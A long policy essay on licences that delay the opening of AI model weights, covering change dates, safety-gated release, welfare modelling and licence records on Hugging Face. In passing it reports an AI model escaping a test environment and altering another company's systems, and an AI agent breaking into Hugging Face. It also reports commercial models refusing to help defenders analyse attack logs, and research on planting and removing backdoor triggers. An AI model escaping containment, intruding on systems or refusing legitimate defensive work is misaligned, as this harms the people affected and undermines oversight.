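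A developer can also keep a new model in beta. xAI announced both Grok 2 and Grok 3 as betas, so a company in its position could argue for months that the new model was not "fully out". Or the developer can sell the replacement under another name. When xAI retired the coding model grok-code-fast-1, it directed customers to grok-build-0.1, whose name looks like the first version of a new product.

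A company could just as easily blur whether it has retired a model. Customers can still request "grok-3" through xAI's API, but Grok 4.3 answers them. xAI openly calls this a retirement, but a less candid company could claim that the service never ended because the name still works. It could also keep the old model running at a very high price, or only for existing customers.

Under the Qt agreement, if the company moves part of Qt into another library, or replaces that part with a substantially equivalent library, the other library counts as part of Qt. The company therefore can't avoid its obligations this way. A model licence needs a similar rule, based on what the developer offers the public rather than what the developer calls it.

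### Wording that outsiders can check

The BSL requires a Change Date, so an event cannot replace it. But the Additional Use Grant may widen what users are allowed to do, and a developer can use it to end the restrictions earlier. Saltmarsh AI could add this to its grant for Tern 2:

> The restriction on General Model Services ends on the earliest of these days, whether or not the Licensor announces it: (a) 1 March 2028; (b) the 90th day after the Licensor or an affiliate first offers the public, under any name or version number and even as a preview, a general-purpose language model that its documentation or marketing presents as an improvement on Tern 2 or a replacement for it; or (c) the 30th day in a row on which the Licensor's public service does not offer the Tern 2 weights to new customers at or below their launch price. Sending requests for Tern 2 to another model does not count as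 offering Tern 2. The Licensor will not transfer its rights in Tern 2 to anyone who has not accepted these terms in writing.

Part (a) matters most, because it applies even if Saltmarsh AI goes bankrupt or finds a way around the other two. Part (b) refers to the company's own public statements, which outsiders can save and date. If the test were something like "when a better model is available", people would argue about benchmarks. Part (c) covers redirected names, closed sign-ups and prohibitive prices. The clause's last sentence follows the Qt agreement, and a lawyer should check whether users could enforce it.

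If xAI had put similar terms on Grok 3, with a final date twelve months after launch, the restrictions would have ended on 7 October 2025, 90 days after the launch of Grok 4. Under the same terms, the restrictions on Grok 4 would have ended by 9 July 2026, whatever xAI named its later models.

Small words in a condition also matter. Read literally, the first condition in the Qt agreement requires only that twelve months have passed since "an" Important Release, so any such release more than a year old would satisfy it. The parties clearly meant the latest one, but others on worse terms might have gone to court over it. Saltmarsh AI avoids a similar problem by writing "first offers" and "in a row".

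Precise wording can also end the protection by accident. A long outage could trigger part (c), and a careless advertisement for a small translation model could trigger part (b). The company could exclude outages that it reports publicly and repairs within 60 days, but each exception gives it another way to delay the end of the restrictions.

A cautious hosting company might still wait until 1 March 2028, because it would bear the legal risk if a court disagreed that an earlier event had ended the restrictions. Saltmarsh AI could reduce that risk by promising to post a notice within a week of any event that ends the restrictions. The restrictions should end even if it forgets to post one.

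## Making release depend on safety

The Tern 2 clause ends the restrictions regardless of what the model can help people do. That is reasonable for a commercial restriction on weights that are already public, because the developer could not recall them after a safety review. A developer that has not yet published its weights can review the model first, and has to decide whether the result should affect the release date.

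### Why only delayed publication holds back misuse

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer update filters, watch for abuse or close accounts. Supporters of open models concede this in an open letter posted by Microsoft (2026), and add that modified versions are hard to trace. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change.

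Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway. A developer that uses expiring restrictions therefore has to finish its safety review before it releases the model. Most people can use a model as large as Kimi K3 only through a host. Ending a hosting restriction on such a model may add slightly to the risk, because more hosts could then offer it and some may not watch for abuse.

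A ban on harmful use may also lapse when the licence changes. Suppose a developer forbids people to use its model for surveillance, and the licence becomes Apache 2.0 after a year. The surveillance ban then ends along with the commercial restrictions. An open-source licence can't include such a ban, so the developer must choose between keeping the ban permanently and making the model open source. Criminals would have ignored the ban, and ordinary law still applies to them, but a company that had respected it may no longer feel bound. The developer should tell users in advance which terms will end.

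### What time improves

Defenders can use a delay to fix weaknesses before attackers get the model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. It gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* compares this to security researchers privately warning a software company before they publish a flaw. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI also reviewed GLM-5.3's security and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August 2026.

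Developers also learn how a model behaves once people use it. Those that host a model can see how people try to misuse it, and outside researchers can find problems that the developers' own tests missed.

As other developers publish comparable models, releasing one more set of weights adds less to what attackers can already do. Thinking Machines relied on this argument when it released its Inkling models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. None of this revealed a material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

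Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a weakness of this comparison as a "moving target". Each release raises the level of risk that the next developer compares its model with, so a series of releases could add a great deal of risk even if every developer correctly concluded that its own model added little.

Waiting does not make the model any less capable, and people can still remove its safeguards. It also does not help with dangers that nobody can patch, such as someone learning how to make a poison. Even when a software vulnerability can be fixed, somebody has to install the update, and a hospital with old equipment may still be exposed after two years.

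### How Commey compares the policies

Commey's paper on who is delayed when a model is withheld also compares four release policies by how much good they do overall. Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's servers. A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model immediately and publishes the weights later, with safeguards. Safeguarded open release publishes the weights on the first day, with refusals and other defaults that a determined user can remove. Minimally restricted release publishes them without most of those safeguards.

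The model has two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, look for substitutes and can strip out safeguards. Opportunistic attackers use only what is easy to get, so safeguards deter many of them. Defenders do more good when more of them have access, because they protect different systems.

Commey scores each policy by its welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit of access, H is the yearly harm, and I is a one-time loss that arises because nobody can recall the weights. The discount rate ρ is 0.35 a year, so later benefits and harms count for much less. H includes misuse by opportunistic attackers and a second kind of harm, which grows at an increasing rate as sophisticated attackers pull further ahead of defenders in capability.

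| Policy | Yearly benefit | Defenders' reach | Yearly opportunistic misuse | One-time loss | Welfare | Share of settings where it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.48, then 1 | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.38 on publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open release | 0.34 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.112 | 43.6% |
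| Minimally restricted release | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The units are arbitrary, and Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument. They give a best window of 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Welfare also changes little near the best length. Commey's formula gives welfare of −1.105 for a six-month window, −1.082 for one year and −1.069 for two.

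#### Where the window's advantage comes from

The window gives defenders a head start if they deploy their protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so the chance is 60 per cent for a six-month window, 70 per cent for a year and 72 per cent for 1.72 years. Nearly all of the benefit of the head start therefore comes from the first year.

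More surprisingly, the head start does not explain why the window wins. Splitting the difference between the 1.72-year window and immediate safeguarded release into its parts gives these figures:

| Effect of waiting | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Less opportunistic misuse during the window | +0.27 |
| The one-time loss comes later, so it counts for less | +0.17 |
| Fewer people benefit from the model during the window | −0.22 |
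| Other costs of delay | −0.17 |
| Balance between defenders and sophisticated attackers | −0.01 |
| Total | +0.04 |

The selected defenders have only about half the reach that a public release would give, which cancels out their early start. The window is the better option because it keeps opportunistic attackers away for a while and postpones a loss that Commey discounts heavily.

Small changes can therefore reverse the result. Immediate release does as well as delayed release if the one-time loss is about 0.27 instead of 0.38, or if the cost of delay is 0.13 a year instead of 0.10. It also does better than every window up to two years if the discount rate is 10 per cent. The discount rate matters because people who worry about catastrophes may not want to discount a loss by half for happening two years later.

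#### How often each policy wins

The last column of the table of policies comes from 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the rates at which people find substitutes, the level of misuse and the cost of delay. Commey kept the discount rate fixed. Controlled access is the best policy in 2.5 per cent of cases where opportunistic misuse is lowest and 38.2 per cent where it is highest. The share of cases in which safeguarded open release is best rises from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent as extra defenders become more productive.

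These percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access won 32.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as safeguarded release at 33.4 per cent. Many of the window's 642 wins were also close, with 118 decided by less than 0.01.

The model assumes that the developer always publishes on the announced date and that none of the selected defenders leaks the weights, and both assumptions favour the window. It also ignores any substitutes that other defenders find while they wait, which works against the window.

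How fast defenders work matters more to a licence designer than the exact figure of 1.72 years. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year window gives only an 11 per cent chance of a head start. Commey suggests tying the window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. A developer that does this should also set a date for reviewing progress, so that slow defenders do not extend the delay indefinitely.

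### Staged and tiered release

Thinking Machines proposes a staged path from hosted access to open weights:

- Defenders get early access through an API, so that they can find and fix weaknesses.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model, for example to build systems that detect attacks.
- Vetted researchers can examine its internal workings.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows how people might misuse the model once the controls come off.
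- The company publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

The company says that the stages do not lead automatically to publication. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process. The plan is sensible as a research programme, but customers cannot rely on it as a promise to publish. The plan is similar to making release depend on the developer's own judgement, except that the company has explained what it will look at.

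DeepSeek has gone further towards a rule tying release to safety. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, the policy DeepSeek published in December 2026 assesses each model's potential for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. A model that is weaker than the best open models in a given area needs only routine checks before release. One that matches or beats the open models but trails the leading closed ones needs extra assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee, and may be released in stages. If a model matches the best closed models in even one dangerous area, DeepSeek must establish a sufficient safety margin before publishing the weights. Otherwise, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

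Because DeepSeek compares each model with others, the same weights can move to a less strict level over time. A model that matches today's best closed systems will trail the best ones after a few more launches. Reaching the lowest level takes longer, because another developer has to publish a better open model first. If every developer adopted this rule, each could be waiting for another to publish first.

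Özcan and colleagues want common standards instead of separate company policies. They point out that Anthropic flagged the weapons risk of its closed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Under their proposal, government AI safety institutes would help set thresholds, and developers would open a model in proportion to how safe they could show it to be. Most models could still be open. Only verified researchers could download the weights of a frontier model above the threshold, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank screen scientists who use their records. Others could experiment with the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

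Restricted downloads would suit a developer that wants to help researchers before the public release date, but they are less secure than hosted access because a single leak could make the weights public. The proposal also does not guarantee eventual openness, as Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough for any open tier.

### Releasing a small version sooner

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), researchers at the company Martian, suggest another way to avoid waiting. In *Position*, they propose requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data, distil it from the large model and limit it to 0.5 to 5 per cent of the large model's size. The analog would have to pass a security evaluation before its release under a permissive licence. The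 researchers estimate that a model with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, mostly for 5,700 hours of computing to train it.

They argue that researchers could develop safety methods on the small model and transfer them to the large one. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion weights and found a way to adjust its internal activity so that the trigger stopped working. They then translated the adjustment for models several times larger, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. This is encouraging, but two of the people behind the proposal work on this kind of transfer, and the largest model tested had only 3 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.

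The size limit may also allow fairly powerful models. At 5 per cent, an analog of K3 would have 140 billion weights, which is too large for most home computers, and it might have some of the dangerous abilities that justified withholding the original. At 0.5 per cent, it would have 14 billion weights and be safer to publish, but less like the original.

An analog helps researchers more than customers, because a company that has built a product around the large model still has to wait for its weights. Upadhyay and colleagues would also let the permissive licence prohibit uses such as military work, but a licence with that term would not be open source.

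### The objections to safety review

Some people fear that reviews would be used to block release permanently. In *6 months to live for open models*, published in July, Lambert (2026) predicted that the US government would soon ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, expected open models to be reviewed more slowly than closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers lobby more effectively. An American ban would not stop attackers from downloading a model that remained legal elsewhere. Restrictions on closed models can also fail, as when outsiders gained access to Mythos while Anthropic limited it to a small private group.

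The US government had not imposed such a ban by early December, and Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights in November. But events in China lend some support to Lambert's worry. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of theirs. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and "world-leading" language models could face restrictions abroad. If the rule takes effect, it could forbid a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already promised to release.

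AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to keeping open models permanently weaker than closed ones. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent their most important tools from a few companies. It proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk. A time limit partly meets this objection, because dependence on the developer for a given model ends on a known date. But if the developer always publishes its models two years late, everyone else still depends on it for the current ones.

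One premise of that argument has weakened. In August 2025, the argument's supporters could say that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. Since then, Mythos has shown what a model can do with software flaws, and the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in fourteen countries.

Delaying release can also harm defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried refused to process real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. A defender without a capable model of its own would have been stuck. The case is only indirect evidence, however, because the refusals came from safeguards rather than a release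 delay. The attacker was also an internal OpenAI research model, and open weights might not have prevented the attack.

AI Frontiers accepts that governments could require independent testing before release, as long as the developer makes the final decision. That seems a reasonable compromise for most models, because it produces evidence without letting a reviewer block release by doing nothing.

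### How the US testing framework treats open weights

The US government does not currently require such a test for open models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme under which companies could give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented the resulting framework to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who knew about the meetings, reported that the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

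The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption includes Chinese open-weight models. The details are hard to check because the White House had not published the framework's text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The exemption has an odd effect on time-delayed release. The framework appears not to apply if a company publishes a powerful model's weights on the first day. If the company sells hosted access for a year first, the model is closed at launch and could go through the voluntary test. The reported terms include no further review when the company then publishes the weights, although it cannot reverse that step.

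Critics want the government to remove the exemption. Tech Policy Press published an argument that Meta should not be able to skip testing for Muse Spark 1.2 just because it planned to publish the weights. The previous version, which was closed, had escaped a test environment and altered another company's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory review of both open and closed models. NTIA had earlier recommended that the government set criteria for which models to test before developers make their weights widely available. The day after the meeting, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the testing to open-weight models.

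A developer promising delayed publication therefore cannot count on a government test to decide whether the model can be released, but should not assume that there will never be one. It could include a term in the promise that suspends the release date if the law prohibits publication.

### A fixed date, a safety test or both

| | Fixed date | Safety test | Date that a failed test can postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
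| If nobody acts | The weights are overdue | The weights stay private | The weights are overdue |
| Main risk | The developer publishes a model that it has found to be dangerous | The developer never decides that the model is safe enough | The developer keeps postponing |
| What outsiders can check | Whether the weights appeared | Only what the developer discloses about its tests | The date, and the reasons if the developer has to publish them |
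| Suitable for | Models no more capable than existing open ones | Models far ahead of anything public | Models in between |

A fixed release date is the best choice when similar weights are already public, because further delay would protect hardly anyone. For a more capable model, a fixed date forces the developer to choose between breaking its promise and publishing weights it thinks are dangerous.

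A safety test avoids that choice, but a model may never pass it. Tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests of a model "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic said in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping some state weapons programmes. If a promise requires proof of safety, the developer may never have to publish a highly capable model.

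The third option reverses the burden of proof, so the developer publishes on the announced date unless a test finds a specific danger. Anthropic used a similar arrangement for a closed model in November 2026. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company delayed the launch by six weeks, and that Amodei said it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories wanting legal protection for cooperating on security commit to releasing capable open-weight models regularly, once each passes an independent evaluation. Under that wording, a missing evaluation would still delay the release, so the proposal is closer to a safety test than to a fixed release date.

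The rule for late tests matters as much as the rule for failed ones. Under one proposal for mandatory US testing, developers could release a model if the government's evaluators missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the requirement would bind developers only if the evaluators had enough staff to meet the deadline. Without a deadline, though, a staff shortage would delay every release.

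Suppose that Saltmarsh AI decides to withhold the weights of Tern 3, a stronger model, for a year after it launches the hosted service. It could promise the following:

> The Licensor will publish the Tern 3 weights under the Apache License, Version 2.0, on 1 June 2029. It may postpone that date by up to six months at a time, but only if an evaluator outside the company has reported within the past 60 days that publication would substantially increase the risk of serious harm beyond what public models already allow. On the day it postpones, the Licensor will publish the evaluator's conclusion and the new date. If the Licensor has postponed three times and the evaluator still reports that risk, the Licensor will announce that it does not plan to publish the weights.

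The company has to obtain a new report for every postponement, so it cannot simply let the date slip. It publishes the evaluator's conclusion but can keep back details that would help attackers. The evaluator may still favour the company that pays it, though using several evaluators or a public institute would reduce this problem. The word "substantially" also leaves room for disagreement.

A model that is far more capable than any public one should not be published by default when its evaluator is late. Publishing it risks a mistake that nobody can undo, while waiting another month usually does much less harm. For such a model, Saltmarsh AI could require a completed report before publication, with a deadline for commissioning it and a public explanation if the report does not arrive.

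Unlike the commercial clause for Tern 2, this clause sets no final date by which the weights must be released, because a forced release would defeat the purpose of the test. After three postponements, customers get a clear answer and can make other plans. Saltmarsh AI could soften a refusal by publishing a small version of Tern 3, or by letting verified researchers work with the full model on its servers.

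## Carrying out the change and relying on it

A licence that includes its own end date changes automatically. Joshi, Mäkelä and Wikman (2018) explained in *MaxScale license* that version 2.1 of MariaDB's MaxScale would become GPL software on 1 July 2019 "without any further action needed by anyone". Users still have to work out which files the date covers, and may not find the answer on the project's own pages.

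### Which version a date covers

The BSL applies separately to each version, so a product with many releases has many end dates. Schoen and colleagues found that most of the projects they surveyed had no clearly visible, systematic way to update the licence as development continued. For some projects, they could not tell at first glance which versions the Change Date covered. Some modern software has no regular releases, so there is no obvious date to count from.

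The database company Materialize uses a bot to move its Change Date forward every day, so that the date is always four years away. Older copies of the code keep their earlier dates and will become open source, though someone who reads only the current licence might conclude that the code never will. For example, if a file was published on 1 March 2025 and hasn't changed since, the copy from that day has a Change Date of 1 March 2029, while a copy from a year later contains the same file with a date of 1 March 2030. A user can rely on the earlier date, but may have to find the older copy to prove it.

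Bug fixes cause a similar problem if each one restarts the delay. Until a few years ago, MariaDB reset MaxScale's Change Date with every maintenance release, according to MariaDB's *MaxScale Overview* (2024). It now counts three years from the first release in each series. Cockroach Labs does the same for its database, CockroachDB, so every test version and minor update in a series becomes available under Apache 2.0 on the same day. Under this rule, if a security fix comes out 18 months into the three-year period, users of the fixed version wait another 18 months for the licence to change. Under MariaDB's old rule they would have waited three years, and each further fix they installed would have postponed the change again.

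AI models are easier to date than most software because developers release them as distinct sets of files. A developer that later uploads corrected weights should give them the original Change Date, since a correction rarely justifies another full period of protection.

*PolyForm Countdown* (Mitchell, 2023) recommends adding its notice for scheduling a licence change to the licence file inside each release archive, so that later work in the public repository does not affect the archive's date. The notice reached version 1.0.0 in December 2023.

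### Updating the labels and files

The licence changes automatically, but someone has to update the web pages and labels that state it. ArcticDB does better than most projects by publishing a table with the conversion date of each version, from 16 March 2025 for version 1.0 to 5 April 2026 for version 4.4. All thirteen dates in that table have now passed. But a later copy of the table on ArcticDB's page at PyPI, a site for downloading Python packages, still lists version 1.0 under the BSL, so readers have to work out from the dates which licence applies.

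MariaDB's pages have been harder to follow. One user could not find out which MaxScale versions were under the GPL and asked for "the exact license policy". Gilfillan, in *what is maxscale license policy by all version?*, advised checking the licence file in each version's source code, and confirmed that the latest version of MaxScale 2.2 had changed to the GPL. An older MariaDB page gives a four-year delay for versions 2.4.3 and later, while a newer page gives three years for versions 2.4.3 to 24.02. For MaxScale 21.06, released in June 2021, the project's own MariaDB table dates the licence change to 3 June 2024, which matches the shorter delay.

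On the Change Date, a developer should therefore do four things:

- Add the full text of the new licence to the repository.
- Keep the old licence file, because it proves when and how the terms changed.
- Change the licence label, the README and the documentation.
- Announce the exact version that has become free, and name any later versions that have not.

If the developer forgets to update the licence on the model's page, users still have their new rights. But a company's compliance department may see "Business Source License" there and refuse to approve the model, so the company could not use those rights in practice.

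### Missing licence texts on Hugging Face

Changing only the label would leave a model without the text of the licence it claims to have, which is a common problem. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether models on Hugging Face that claim to have a permissive licence actually include it. They traced 28,724 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and someone else's application that used the model, all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. They then used ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, to look for the full licence and a copyright notice.

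| | Number checked | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most-followed verified organisations had both the text and the notice. Jewitt and colleagues think the design of the two sites explains much of the gap. GitHub's users expect a licence file beside the code, whereas Hugging Face's users normally choose a licence as a label on the model's page.

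The search covered only files whose names suggested a licence, notice or README. The researchers estimate that this method finds 93.6 per cent of what a full search would, and the remainder is too small to explain the result. The sample is a bigger limitation. It includes only models with a declared training dataset and at least one application that uses them, and other models may be better or worse.

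Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, warn that a user who cannot pass on the required licence text may fall outside the licence and have no permission at all. The risk is probably smaller than they suggest, because a developer that labelled its model "Apache 2.0" would have trouble suing someone for relying on that label. Users can also get the standard Apache text elsewhere and include it. A missing copyright notice is harder to replace, because users may not know whose name to put in it.

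With a time-delayed licence such as the BSL, a user who keeps the licence file has much better evidence than a label provides, because the file names the licensor, the work, the Change Date and the future licence. A developer that deletes the file on the Change Date and changes only the label would destroy some of that evidence. The developer should also include the future licence's text from the start, since the BSL only names that licence.

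Derivatives also need to carry the Change Date. Even when a model had both the licence text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent of the links from such models to applications preserved the notice. A Change Date will probably be lost too, unless the developer puts it in a file that people copy along with the weights.

### What users should check

Moondream 3 Preview, whose licence changes two years after the model's first public release, shows what a user has to do.

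The user first needs to find the release date. Moondream announced the model on 18 September 2025, so the restrictions should end on 18 September 2027. The developer's later revision of the use grant does not restart the period, because it runs from the model's release. If the files went online a few days before or after the announcement, the end date would move by the same amount. A hosting company that plans to launch a service on the first possible day should check the repository's history or wait another week.

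The user should then identify the exact version. Moondream 3.1 is a separate model under Moondream's newer licence, which has no end date, so it will remain restricted when the Preview becomes free. Files in a repository can also change while keeping the same name, so users can record the revision they copied, as LibreYOLO did, or a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does.

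Copies and altered versions may be less clear about when the licence changes. LibreYOLO's page repeats that this happens "two years after first public release of this version", but a reader could take "this version" to mean LibreYOLO's copy. The page for *moondream3 preview 4bit*, a compressed version, describes it as a derivative of a model that came out under the BSL. In both cases the user has to check the original release to work out the date. The user should also check whether the maker of the altered version added any terms.

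The licence for bundled code also needs checking. Under the standard instructions on Moondream's model page, the user's computer runs program files from the same repository as the weights. The Moondream licence covers the Preview "including" its weights and derivatives, so it probably covers those files, but it doesn't mention them. A company that needs certainty could ask M87 Labs or use separate software with a clear licence.

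Users should keep their own copies of the weights, the licence, the release announcement and the loading code. A licence does not oblige the developer to keep these files online until the Change Date, and users can't use the rights they gain then without a copy of the model.

The same method works for AI software. Reflex, a tool from the company FastCrest, runs AI models on robots. On FastCrest's *Reflex* page, version 0.4.0 is under Apache 2.0, so anyone satisfied with that version has no date to wait for. FastCrest's licence page covers later versions:

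| Version of Reflex | Licence at release | Free of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4.0 | Apache 2.0 | Already |
| 0.7 | BSL | 29 April 2030, four years after release |
| 0.8 and later BSL versions | BSL | Four years after each version's own release |

A company that upgrades each year would therefore always be using a version that is still restricted. This matters little to a robotics business, because FastCrest allows ordinary commercial use and restricts only competing hosted services. FastCrest's page also lists MongoDB and Sentry among the BSL's users, although neither company uses it. Users should rely on the licence file and treat such pages as a guide.

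### Who uses software after it converts

Software under the BSL has been converting to open-source licences for years, so it offers some evidence of whether anyone benefits from the change. By December 2026, MaxScale versions 21.06, 22.08, 23.02 and 23.08 had passed their Change Dates. CockroachDB 19.2, the first CockroachDB version under the BSL, was due to become Apache 2.0 on 1 October 2022, according to Cockroach Labs' *Licensing FAQs*.

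The best-documented user is Oxide, which sells racks of servers with built-in management software. That software stores its data in CockroachDB. In August 2024 Cockroach Labs announced stricter terms for future releases, and Oxide decided to stay on version 22.1, which would come under the Apache 2.0 licence in May 2025. Oxide could also move to version 22.2, which would do so by 6 December 2025, but not to anything newer. The alternatives were to replace the database, which would take a lot of work, or to accept terms that did not suit a product it ships to customers.

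Spencer Kimball, the chief executive of Cockroach Labs, called Oxide's plan "great" in Runtime's *After Cockroach Labs went proprietary* and saw "no reason not to do that".

Oxide is a favourable case, because it had expected from the start to support the database without help. Its most serious CockroachDB problem in four years was a fault in the operating system. The BSL already allowed Oxide's use, so the change gave it clearer rights, including over patents, but did not allow it to do anything new. Oxide wrote its plan before the conversion, so the plan is good evidence that a customer relied on a Change Date, but weaker evidence of how useful the converted software was. The README for Oxide's version of the database describes it as "BSL-licensed", which has been out of date since version 22.1 converted.

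The change should matter more to ArcticDB's users. According to ArcticDB's *Licensing & Commercial FAQs*, a business needs a commercial agreement for any use of a BSL version, including research that brings it an economic benefit. That is stricter than the terms Schoen and colleagues recorded. After a version converts, a business can run it in production without paying.

A serious drawback of old software is that it may no longer get security fixes. Swanhart (2020), in *Nosql language with plugins*, complained that MariaDB abandoned each MaxScale release, so that nobody could safely use the converted versions in production. Anyone may write a fix for the GPL version, but copying MariaDB's own fix from a version still under the BSL would bring in restricted code, so Swanhart's claim that the licence prohibited people from adding newer fixes is only partly right.

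MariaDB later addressed much of this complaint. By 2024 it had promised to support the GPL version for five years and was trying to get MaxScale into Linux distributions, starting with Fedora. This suggests that a converted version becomes much more useful when the developer keeps maintaining it, though the Fedora plan does not show how many people ran MaxScale.

A two-year-old model will still produce the same answers, because its weights do not need security updates in the way a database does. The code that runs it will need maintenance, though, and new ways of getting round its safeguards will keep working unless somebody retrains it. These problems may not matter much for a factory camera that recognises faulty parts, but a public chatbot would be more exposed to them.

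### If copyright does not cover the weights

All of this assumes that the licence is legally effective. If Dolan is right that weights are merely data, the licence text can work only as a contract.

Some licences seem to be written to bind later recipients. Under Moondream's 2026 licence, anyone who downloads or uses the model accepts the terms, and anyone who redistributes it must pass them on. Each new recipient is supposed to enter a contract too, but this fails if someone redistributes the model without the licence.

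American courts have faced a similar question about other data. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that prohibited commercial use. A federal appeals court enforced the licence against a buyer who put the listings online, although it assumed that copyright did not protect them. The court also said that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street. A host that downloads weights from an unofficial copy could argue that, for the same reason, the licence does not bind it.

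A contract may be unenforceable even against someone who accepted it. In 2022 another federal appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics. The court held that the claim was too close to a copyright claim, and federal copyright law bars states from enforcing equivalent rights. Courts disagree about which contract claims this rule blocks, so a ban on hosting weights might or might not be enforceable.

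The remedies also depend on whether the developer has a copyright claim or only a contract. Jewitt and colleagues note that courts have treated the conditions in open source licences as conditions of copyright permission, so breaking them can be infringement. A copyright owner can then seek a court order to stop the copying and can send takedown notices to sites that host the files. A developer with only a contract usually has to sue the person who broke it and prove its own losses.

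| Who is using the weights | If copyright covers them | If copyright does not cover them |
|---|---|---|
| A competing host that accepted the licence, before the Change Date | Infringes copyright | May be breaking a contract |
| A competing host that got a copy elsewhere without accepting the licence, before the Change Date | Infringes copyright | Probably breaks no rule |
| Anybody, after the Change Date | Has permission under the new licence | Needs no permission, and any contractual restriction has ended |

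Doubt about whether copyright covers model weights hurts the developer much more than the user. The developer needs the law to recognise its rights during the protected period. A company that has waited for the Change Date is free to use the weights either way, so it does not need to know the answer, provided that the licence's end date is clear.

Under Moondream's licence, if a court finds the hosting restriction unenforceable against a user and cannot modify it to make it enforceable, the whole licence ends for that user. This threat works if the user needs the licence to copy the weights. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the user may lose very little.

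### How OpenMDW tries to cover weights

Even after the licence changes, people may not know exactly how freely they can use the model, because rights other than copyright might apply. The EU protects some databases whose makers invested substantially in collecting the contents, and a developer might claim that this protection covers weights or training data. Apache 2.0 expressly grants copyright and patent licences but does not mention database rights. A user would therefore have to argue, with good grounds, that the developer meant to grant every right needed to use the model.

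Version 1.0 of OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation published in 2025, gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights to use the model and everything released with it. The licence therefore does not depend on deciding which kind of right, if any, protects weights. People who redistribute the materials must keep the licence and any notices of origin. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses their permission, unless they are responding to a similar lawsuit against them.

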